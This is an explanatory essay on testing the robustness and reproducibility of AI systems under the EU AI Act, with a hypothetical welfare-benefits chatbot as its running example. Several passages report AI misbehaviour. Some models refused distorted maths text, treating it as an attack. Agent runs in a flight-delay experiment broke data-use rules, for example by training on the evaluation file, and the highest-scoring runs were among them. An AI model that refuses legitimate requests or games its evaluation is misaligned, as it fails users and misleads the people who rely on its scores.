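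Their example compares two research groups that tested similar neural networks for detecting disease in medical images. Both measured the area under the ROC curve before and after a change in the images. One group, working on kidney cancer in tissue samples, altered the images with six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on an American collection that also included other lung abnormalities. A network that resisted all six attacks could still fail on patients from another country. In the AI Act's terms, only the second group tested robustness, because deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity.

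The same analysis works for a generative system, such as a chatbot that searches official guidance to advise people on welfare benefits. It would probably be a high-risk system if a public authority used it to assess eligibility, but perhaps not if it only explained the rules. Its answers can vary freely in wording but must stay consistent on whether the claimant qualifies, how much she would get, when she must apply, and whether a caseworker should take over. Because the public types the messages it receives, spelling mistakes matter more than blurred images, unless claimants can also send photographs of letters. And because the model relies on a search, rewording a question can change which documents it receives as well as how it interprets them.

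| Change | Example | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | The software lists the claimant's details with line breaks instead of commas | Same substance |
| Paraphrase | "Can I claim if I work part-time?" becomes "I've got a part-time job, am I still allowed to claim?" | Same substance |
| Typing errors | "hosuing benfit" | Same substance |
| Language or dialect | The question arrives in Turkish, or in a regional dialect | Same substance, in words the claimant understands |
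| Irrelevant context | The claimant mentions the savings of a sister who lives elsewhere | Same substance |
| Long conversation | Income, rent and children come up one by one over six messages | Same substance as when she gives all the facts at once |
| Unfamiliar subject | A benefit that parliament introduced last month | An answer from the new guidance, or referral to a caseworker |
| Failing tool | The income database does not respond | Another attempt, then a clear warning that the check failed |

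When a benefit is new or a database is failing, the usual answer may be wrong, so the tester has to decide beforehand what would be acceptable. The provider also has to decide how much loss of performance to tolerate. Tamponi and colleagues would allow less where the risks are higher. A typing error that makes the system's answer clumsier does little harm, but one that changes a verdict on eligibility could leave someone unable to pay her rent.

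### Building the test

In a perturbation test, the tester runs the system on ordinary questions to get a baseline, then on altered versions of the same questions, with the same settings and scoring. Most of the work goes into making sure the alterations don't change the right answer or reveal part of it, since either would spoil the comparison.

Alterations that follow fixed rules are the easiest to trust. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studies prompt format using a grammar that varies only the capitals, separators, spacing and numbering around a question. For example, the label "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE -". These changes leave the words and the right answer the same.

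Templates allow larger changes. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school maths problems from the popular benchmark GSM8K and replaced the names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep each new problem sensible, such as requiring a quantity to divide evenly so that the answer is a whole number. A program checked that the original numbers still gave the original answer. The researchers then read ten versions of each problem and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

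Free paraphrases need stricter checks, because no rule guarantees that the meaning survives. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies which of two threatened things a model chooses to protect. For its paraphrase check, a language model rewrote 285 prompts, and the researchers dropped any rewrite that either of two judges rejected on any criterion, leaving 262. They did not repair rejected rewrites or choose among them based on the tested models' answers, which could have biased the result. They found no statistically reliable shift in the four models' behaviour.

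Without a filter like this, a paraphrase can easily change the question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One machine-written paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which removes a step of the reasoning. In a flight-booking example, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me", three in total, which an agent could reasonably take for hand luggage. Similar problems are common in benefits law, where "my partner moved in" and "my partner is staying with me" may describe different legal situations. Someone who knows the rules should therefore approve each paraphrase. For translations and dialects, that person also has to know the language.

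### Four measures

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, or baseline accuracy minus accuracy on the altered questions. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide accuracy on the altered questions by baseline accuracy and cap the result at 1. A fall from 80% to 72% and a fall from 40% to 36% both give 0.9, although the first system loses twice as many correct answers.

With several wordings, a tester can also report the spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as the gap between the best and the worst. If $A_j$ is the accuracy with wording *j*,

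$$\text{spread} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j .$$

A cautious buyer may care more about a model's accuracy on the worst wording than about its average accuracy. The worst wording is often unpredictable, according to the literature review in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), so a provider can't easily find it by intuition.

These measures all compare totals, so they miss changes that cancel out. Per-question consistency avoids this by following each question through all its wordings. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the system answers question *i* correctly in wording *j*, and 0 otherwise. With *N* questions, the share that it answers correctly in every wording is

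$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j y_{ij} .$$

Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to the benefits chatbot in three wordings, and the chatbot gets 80 right each time. The results for the individual questions could look like this:

| Number of wordings answered correctly | Questions |
|---|---|
| Three | 65 |
| Two | 20 |
| One | 5 |
| None | 10 |

The accuracy drop is zero, the spread is zero and the worst wording scores 80%. But the chatbot answers only 65 questions correctly in all three wordings, and for 25 questions the result depends on how the claimant words it. If two people in identical circumstances word the same question differently, the chance that only one gets a correct answer is about one in six (25% × ⅔). A public authority that has to treat like cases alike should give this inconsistency more weight than the steady 80% accuracy.

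The figure of 65 can also fall, but not rise, as the tester adds more wordings, so a provider who reports it should say how many there were. Part of the gap between 80 and 65 may come from chance rather than wording, and repeated runs of the original questions show how much.

### How the metric can flatter a system

All four measures depend on a judgement of which answers are correct. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model may therefore look more robust under one accuracy metric than another. They compare this to "fairness hacking", which means choosing favourable metrics in research on algorithmic fairness.

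The system in the earlier example meets each of 13 independent criteria 95% of the time. If typing errors in the questions cut this to 92%, a provider who reports the average score can declare a loss of three percentage points, but the share of answers that meet all 13 criteria falls from 51% to 34%. Accuracy alone would also not show that a chatbot declines a question when it is spelled correctly but guesses wrongly when it is misspelled.

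A metric can also make a system look more fragile than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first used a common automatic method that counts the option the model rates most probable as its answer. The accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model marked Gemma-2's written answers, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. A better marking program can also reduce the variation. On maths problems, where the program recognised equivalent expressions, results were about as steady as when a language model did the marking.

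Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of rigid marking. This holds for average scores, but the verdicts on some individual questions changed with the template even when people did the marking. They marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks in all 12 templates, and 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average hardly moved, and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Rigid marking is also the fairer test when other software has to read the system's output. If a form-filling program expects the letter of an option, for example, an answer in the wrong format is a real failure.

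### From fragile prompts to sturdier models

Early experiments found that prompt formatting alone could greatly change a model's accuracy. Sclar and colleagues tested open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on 53 tasks, mostly with ten randomly chosen formats per task. The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. To save computation, they tested mainly the formats that looked best or worst so far instead of running every format on every question. With GPT-3.5 and 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest 56. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

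A later review, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reports an equally severe result for paraphrases. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompts and about 45 percentage points higher with its best.

Mirzadeh and colleagues varied the content of questions rather than their form. They generated 50 versions of each of their 100 templates, giving 50 parallel tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, though chance alone can produce a gap that large across 50 tests of this size. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was toward the high end of the scores on the new versions, possibly because the originals had leaked into the training data. The researchers also added an irrelevant detail to some problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are slightly smaller than average.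 Many models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65%, and the researchers concluded that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning.

Later work has weakened that conclusion, at least as a general claim. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined 20 models and found that the new versions of the problems had a statistically significant effect on only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 starting problems and found that adding distracting text caused performance to collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Changes of format and wording had little effect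 on the stronger models.

All 14 models in *GSM-SEM* (2026) still did significantly worse on problems whose content the researchers had changed more deeply, although people had validated every problem in the sample. A validated problem can be harder than the original, so the drop may reflect greater difficulty as well as fragility. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to maths problems. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while open-weight models lost far more, and some fell to 0% on certain transformations. All the models handled substitutions of meaning fairly well but had more trouble with distorted text. Some refused to answer because they treated the distorted text as an attack, so a benefits chatbot with this fault could refuse to help people who spell badly.

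The findings on agents are less encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service tasks and on research tasks that need web browsing and files. They gave each task in five paraphrases that imitated real typing, with abbreviations, fragments and small errors. Sensitivity to wording still varied a lot between models, and the newest ones generally showed only modest improvement. An agent takes many steps, so an early misreading can spoil later steps, which may explain part of the contrast with the maths results. However, the customer-service test had only 26 tasks, so one task more or less in a single run changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The flaws in the sample paraphrases also suggest that some of the measured sensitivity came from the test rather than the models.

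Differences in scores between languages can also come partly from the test. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared multiple-choice scores across languages, scoring each answer option by its most favourable paraphrase instead of a single fixed phrasing. This narrowed the gaps between languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on one pair of science benchmarks and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on a test of everyday situations. A provider should check whether the Spanish reference answers sound natural before concluding that a chatbot knows less in Spanish than in English.

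### Long conversations

Model performance drops more when users reveal a problem bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user supply them over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models tended to guess at missing facts, propose a solution too early, and then stick to it.

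*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The newer models lost less, but still much more than recent leading models lose from rewording. Grok 4.5 had the highest score when it received everything at once but not the smallest loss, so a good result on complete questions is a poor guide to performance in conversations.

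To find out why, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right-or-wrong result, 51% of the failed conversations then succeeded, and 15% of the successful ones failed. A model's earlier replies can therefore cause it to fail, but simply deleting them is risky.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, studied systems built much like the benefits chatbot. They combined ten language models with seven ways of searching a document collection, and used 750 questions that require several facts. The model that rewrote the questions as clues sometimes included an intermediate answer, so they tightened its rules and reviewed every set of clues by hand. They also tried giving all the clues in one message, which separates the effect of rewording from the effect of the conversation.

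Spreading a question over several messages lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average when the search used all of the user's messages, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. These losses look smaller in absolute terms, at 5.1 and 7.1 points. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most. The loss to users may be larger, because Handa and Azad scored each conversation by its best answer. A claimant who acted on an earlier, wrong answer would still count as well served. For some search methods, repeating the earlier information nearly removed the loss, so a provider could try having the software restate the claimant's income, rent and family situation before each search.

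Results from real conversations are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75 for the first question to 59 by the third, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72 to 47. The scores may have fallen only because the follow-up questions were harder. A tester can check this by also asking each follow-up on its own, with all the necessary facts included.

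### When tools fail

Agents also have to cope with faults in the software they use. Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out, return server errors or send back incomplete data. In a separate test, they renamed data fields and changed date formats. Most models scored close to the maximum on both tests. Rabanser and colleagues caution that the format changes cover only some of what agents meet in practice.

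The test of tool faults also seems to have been mild. Each call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode the test software then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in about 10% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment ran that way, the agent itself had to handle a fault in only about 2% of calls. A near-perfect score under those conditions is weak evidence that a benefits chatbot would behave well if its income database were down all morning.

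### Feedback loops

A system's own output can also change its later input. Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to "eliminate or reduce" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Nolte and colleagues read this as covering online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters from new data. They argue that a model with fixed parameters is not exempt in practice, because its outputs can change its users' behaviour. If that lowers the model's accuracy over time, the provider may still have to act under the general duty of consistent performance in Article 15(1).

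The benefits chatbot could learn from its own output if the provider retrained it on past conversations that users had rated as helpful. Users might give a good rating to an answer that was confident but wrong. The provider could create a similar loop without retraining by adding past answers to the searchable guidance, because the chatbot would then retrieve its own mistakes and repeat them. Whether this second loop counts as "learning" under Article 15(4) is debatable.

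Some errors also keep the provider from getting the data that would reveal them. If the chatbot wrongly tells part-time workers that they don't qualify, many will never apply, so the provider won't see the successful claims that would have contradicted the advice. Nolte and colleagues describe this problem as selection bias, because the new data no longer represent the whole population. The provider can counter it by having caseworkers check a random sample of conversations, including those that ended without a claim.

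Small errors can build up over repeated updates. Suppose each update introduces errors on a share *n* of topics, and a share *s* of the existing errors survives. The error rate after update *t* is then

$$e_t = n + s\,e_{t-1}, \quad\text{which approaches}\quad \frac{n}{1-s}.$$

If *n* is 2%, *s* is 80% and the system starts without errors, the error rate climbs from 2% to 3.6%, then 4.9%, and eventually approaches 10%. No single update adds more than two percentage points, so a provider that compares each version only with the previous one may approve them all. The provider would see the rise if it compared every version with the first, using questions whose reference answers come from people and never enter the training data or the searchable guidance.

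## Reproducing a model's answers and a test's results

A system can give different answers to the same question. A tester may therefore want to know whether it produces the same output twice, whether it succeeds on every attempt, or whether another team could run the same test and get the same score. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A translation tool may choose different words each time and still always be right. A coding agent may fix any given bug on only half of its attempts, yet score within a few points of 50% on every run of a 500-bug test, because chance differences average out across the bugs.

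### What the Code of Practice means by reproducibility

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent evaluation results from the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can check, repeat or improve on the results. Providers that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter commit to reproducibility, internal validity (whether a result is correct for the test itself) and external validity (whether it is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere). They must also give their evaluation teams enough computing power to re-run tests.

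The Code gives several examples of how a provider may show reproducibility:

- successful peer review, or a successful repetition by independent third parties
- secure release to the AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose AI, of enough test data, code and documentation, including details of the test environment, the computers and the techniques used to get the best performance out of the model
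- the use of publicly available interfaces, tools and technical standards for evaluation.

A provider can choose among these options because "and/or" connects them, but they differ greatly in strength. An independent team that repeats a test and gets the same result directly shows that the result is reproducible. Peer reviewers often read a paper without running anything. A public interface lets outsiders try to reproduce a result but does not show that they would succeed.

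The Code does not define "consistent" either. If a provider reports 80% and an outside team gets 77%, one cannot tell from the definition alone whether the result is reproducible, because that depends on how much a score varies by chance.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model repeat its answer exactly. On a commercial server it often doesn't, because of rounding.

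Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each step. The order of an addition can therefore change its result. mbgsec (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quotes an extreme example from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. The differences inside a language model are usually far smaller. In *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, Chugh added the same thousand random numbers in two ways and got −48.028275 with chunks of 256 and −48.028282 with chunks of 250.

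A model calculates each token's score from an enormous number of sums like this one. The chips split long sums into parts, add up each part and combine the results. If they always split the sums the same way, the rounding errors would be the same every time, and so would the answer.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order varies mainly because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch. The server's software chooses how to split the sums partly by the size of the batch. The number of people using the service changes from moment to moment, which changes the splitting and therefore the rounding. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but the lab found that this rarely matters when a language model is answering questions. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that changing batch sizes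 are the main reason why nearly all hosted models give varying answers, and that they affect models on ordinary processors as well as on graphics chips.

Most of these tiny errors have no effect, because the top token leads by a wide margin. When two tokens are almost tied, though, an error can change which one the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model picked "have" instead, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

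When a model runs as an agent, such a difference can decide whether a task succeeds or fails. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the same agent, at temperature zero, to add a function to a piece of web software. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. The first attempt searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

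### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in September 2025. Chugh recounts that the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference may not have changed the facts. The experiment counted different texts, so it doesn't show how many of them a reader would regard as different answers.

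Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by testing four small open models on mathematics and programming problems, with each model always picking the most likely token. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. They also compared three number formats. BF16, the common choice, uses 16 bits per number and is coarse enough to store 1.00012 as 1. FP16 also uses 16 bits but divides them differently, which makes it somewhat more precise. FP32 uses 32 bits and is far more precise.

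The largest effect appeared with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24. Across the 12 set-ups, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. On a different test with 500 problems, its standard deviation in BF16 was about one point. Much of the 9.15-point figure is therefore due to the small size of AIME'24, where nine points amount to fewer than three problems. Even on the larger test, more than 90% of the individual answers diverged between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

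The two models that answered without long reasoning varied less, by under two points on AIME'24. Long reasoning gives more opportunities for a near-tie, after which the rest of the answer can change. None of the models had more than about eight billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for today's leading models. The mechanism does not depend on size, however, and *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still found it in much larger open models. Changing only the load on a server running standard software changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

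### What identical answers cost

One remedy is to calculate with more precise numbers, so that rounding errors rarely decide a tie. Yuan and colleagues report that the 32-bit format FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with the 16-bit format BF16. They propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

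The other remedy is to split the sums in the same way whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers from Qwen3-235B were identical, but the method was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

Others soon reduced the slowdown, although it depends heavily on the model and the traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open program for running language models. In 50 trials on one set of prompts, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero, because users can fix the seed,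 the number from which the software generates its random draws. SGLang's developers still recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

When a server processes different users' requests together, one request that needs a deterministic answer can also slow the others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed such an answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and the server's output fell by 56%.

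Deterministic methods from the second half of 2026 are faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps answers deterministic by controlling the size and shape of the batches, and produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods. Xin and colleagues kept the fast ways of splitting sums but fixed the choice among them in advance. Their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, while the built-in deterministic modes of two popular programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They tested two open models, each on four chips, and tuned the method to the expected traffic, so a provider with unpredictable traffic may do worse.

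With costs this low, speed is no longer a strong reason to refuse deterministic answers where they are useful. But the guarantee is narrower than it sounds. Xin and colleagues write an answer *y* as

$$y = F(x, s;\, M, D, T;\, B)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *s* the seed, *M* the model, *D* the software and hardware, *T* the fixed settings and *B* everything else on the server at that moment. Their method removes the influence of *B*. A different chip or a software update can still change the answer. And a company that rents a hosted model usually controls only the prompt and a few settings, so it depends on the model's provider to offer a deterministic mode.

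### Error bars for a test score

A test score can be reproducible even if no individual answer is. How close two scores should be is a question for statistics.

Suppose a system answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of those that users might ask. The standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

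This uncertainty has two sources. The tester happened to pick these 500 questions, and the system happened to give these answers to them. Let $p_i$ be the system's chance of answering question *i* correctly. If it answers each of *N* questions *K* times, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{K}\right)}$$

where the bar means an average over questions. More runs shrink only the part that contains *K*. For example, let the system always answer 350 of the questions correctly, always fail 50, and get the other 100 right half the time. One run has a standard error of 1.8 points. Ten runs reduce it to 1.5 points, and a million runs would leave it at 1.5. To halve the original error, the tester needs 2,000 questions.

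The outside team that gets 77% uses the same 500 questions, so only random variation in the model's answers can make its score differ from the provider's. In the example, this variation has a standard deviation of one percentage point per run, so two single runs should differ by less than 2.8 points 95% of the time. A gap of three points is therefore slightly suspicious, even though it lies well within the 95% interval for the provider's score. A provider should publish the variation between runs as well as the standard error, so that others can judge whether they have reproduced its result.

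*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends asking each question several times. It also recommends adjusting the standard error when questions come in groups, such as ten questions about one contract, because results within a group are likely to rise and fall together. When two models answer the same questions, it recommends comparing them question by question. If both score about 80% on 500 questions, treating the scores as unrelated gives their difference a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the models get different results on only 10% of the questions, the question-by-question comparison reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points.

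### How many runs an agent needs

Agents vary more from run to run than the simple example suggests. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults. They paired each model with two kinds of agent software, the program that controls what a model sees, which tools it can use and when it continues. They ran every combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developer recommends, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

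The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, it cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the two programs. Testers who choose temperature zero for reproducibility may therefore measure a worse system than the one customers use.

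From these figures, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a fair comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the difference to detect, their results closely follow the rule

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

for each agent. This assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median standard deviation, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. A single run is enough for a ten-point improvement. These numbers concern performance on the same 500 tasks, so even a difference that 36 runs confirm may not hold for other tasks.

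A company that tries agents on a single job of its own needs still more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents improved a program that predicts which flights will leave late. Six combinations of agent software and model were run 52 times each and scored on a million flights the agents never saw. The standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107 on a scale from 0 to 1) was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages (0.0095). With three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A reliable ranking would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

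### Succeeding every time

An average over runs does not show whether a user can rely on the system for a particular task. If an agent succeeds at a task in 90% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At that success rate, an agent that processes one invoice of the same kind each day would probably make its first mistake within about a week.

This calculation applies to one task, or to several equally hard ones. An agent that averages 90% success across many tasks might always succeed at 90% of them and always fail at the rest. It would then succeed eight times in a row at those 90%, and its users could learn which tasks to avoid.

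Testers use two measures to tell such cases apart. If $p_i$ is the chance of success at task *i*,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k .$$

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated both for DeepSWE-preview with the agent software used in its training. It solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The agent was thus fairly reliable on a small group of tasks, consistently failed on a larger group and had mixed results on the rest.

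All three figures are valid, but their usefulness depends on whether someone can recognise a good result. A programmer who can test five proposed repairs and keep the one that works benefits from pass@5. An employer whose CV-screening tool handles each application once, with no obvious sign of an error, should look at how likely a single attempt is to succeed and how often repeated attempts agree.

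Picking the best attempt also needs care. In the flight experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, for example by training on the evaluation file. They included the seven highest-scoring runs. After rejecting such runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the best of three attempts was reliably better than a single attempt, but that three attempts were far too few to rank the agents.

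### Repeating published comparisons

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested several small models whose developers had reported large gains in mathematical reasoning. They used one set of software, hardware and settings for all of them and averaged the results over several runs. Every AIME'24 score that they compared with a published figure came out lower:

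| Model | Published score | Score on re-testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 29.7% | −17.0 points |
| FastCuRL-1.5B | 43.1% | 36.3% | −6.8 points |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 37.0% | −6.1 points |
| II-1.5B | 34.2% | 32.0% | −2.2 points |

All four started from the same base model. The improvements they showed were no larger than the variation in the base model's own score when the researchers changed the seed or the sampling settings.

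Chance accounts for some of the problem. Scores on AIME'24, a 30-question test, varied by up to 15 points when only the seed changed, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least 30 runs on a test that small. But chance can hardly explain the 17-point drop, because they list the original OpenRS3 figure as an average of 32 runs, which would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Most of the drop must come from differences in the set-up.

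Such differences were common among the open reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed. The developers had used temperatures from 0 to 1, answer limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and between one and 64 runs. A model that needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem will fail it under a limit of 3,000.

The re-tests covered small models, mostly trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. Models trained on worked examples held up better. The results don't show that the scores of large commercial models are inflated to the same degree. Those scores are harder to check because outsiders can't download most of the leading models, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues could download the ones they tested.

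### What stops outsiders from repeating a test

When a provider retires a hosted model, nobody outside the company can run the test again. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent software versions and model names, but they could not fix which build of a model answered, how busy the server was or where it sent their requests. They point out that no team using a hosted model can. Scores recorded in March and June under the same model name may therefore come from different systems.

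Some settings are also invisible or easy to overlook. In the flight experiment, the researchers did not specify how much reasoning effort the models should use, so the servers used each model's default, which for some models was the highest level. If the host lowered the default, another team could run the same code and test a weaker system without noticing. The team could also miss a change in the instructions that a host adds before the user's prompt.

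Private test questions, such as those in AA-Omniscience, guard against contamination but prevent others from repeating that part of the test. An independent evaluator with confidential access can repeat it without making the questions public, but everyone else has to trust the evaluator.

The agent software can matter more than all of these. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2, an open model from Mistral, solved 63.5% of the tasks with one agent program and 34.9% with the other, at the same temperature. That gap of nearly 29 points is much larger than the variation between identical runs, which was at most six points.

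GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, shows the same effect. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for the model with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%. Both scores are genuine. The standard set-up compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one shows what this model can do with software that suits it, which is closer to what the Code of Practice calls for in tests of dangerous capabilities. An outside team that tried to reproduce the 100% with the standard software would probably fail and might wrongly conclude that the first score was false. Anyone publishing a score should therefore name the model, the agent software and the software's version.

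### When the exact words matter

Identical output is worth the drawbacks when someone has to replay a particular event. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives exact replay, audit trails and records of individual test answers as examples. An engineer looking for the cause of a rare failure needs to reproduce it. A customer who suspects that a host is secretly running a cheaper model could re-run some requests on a trusted copy of the promised model and compare the answers, but this works only if that model gives identical answers on both systems.

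A saved log often makes it unnecessary to reproduce a model's answer. If a rejected applicant asks what a CV-screening tool wrote about her, the employer can look it up. But if she suspects that her age influenced the result, an investigator has to run her application again with a different date of birth. If the software is deterministic, one run of each version of the application shows whether the change altered the result. If the output can vary between runs, the investigator has to run both versions many times and compare how often each leads to an invitation, which takes longer but also gives more information.

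For most other purposes, it is enough that the share of good answers stays the same, even if the wording varies. A declared accuracy of 88% describes many answers taken together, and Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems "perform consistently" in the same way. Yuan and colleagues advise testers who have the resources to use a temperature above zero, run the test several times, and report the average accuracy, the average answer length and error bars. They recommend FP32 for testers who rely on a single run at temperature zero. Averaging over more runs made the scores steadier. For the model with the 9-point variation, the standard deviation between set-ups in BF16 was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 sampled runs and 0.4 when they averaged 64.

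Decisions about individuals fall in between. Suppose a CV-screening tool invites an applicant in 60% of runs. The distribution of its results may be stable, but her result still depends on chance. A deterministic mode would give her the same result every time, but that result would be no less arbitrary, since an extra comma in her CV might reverse it. The provider could instead run each application several times and send those with mixed results to a recruiter. The wording of the tool's explanations could still vary.

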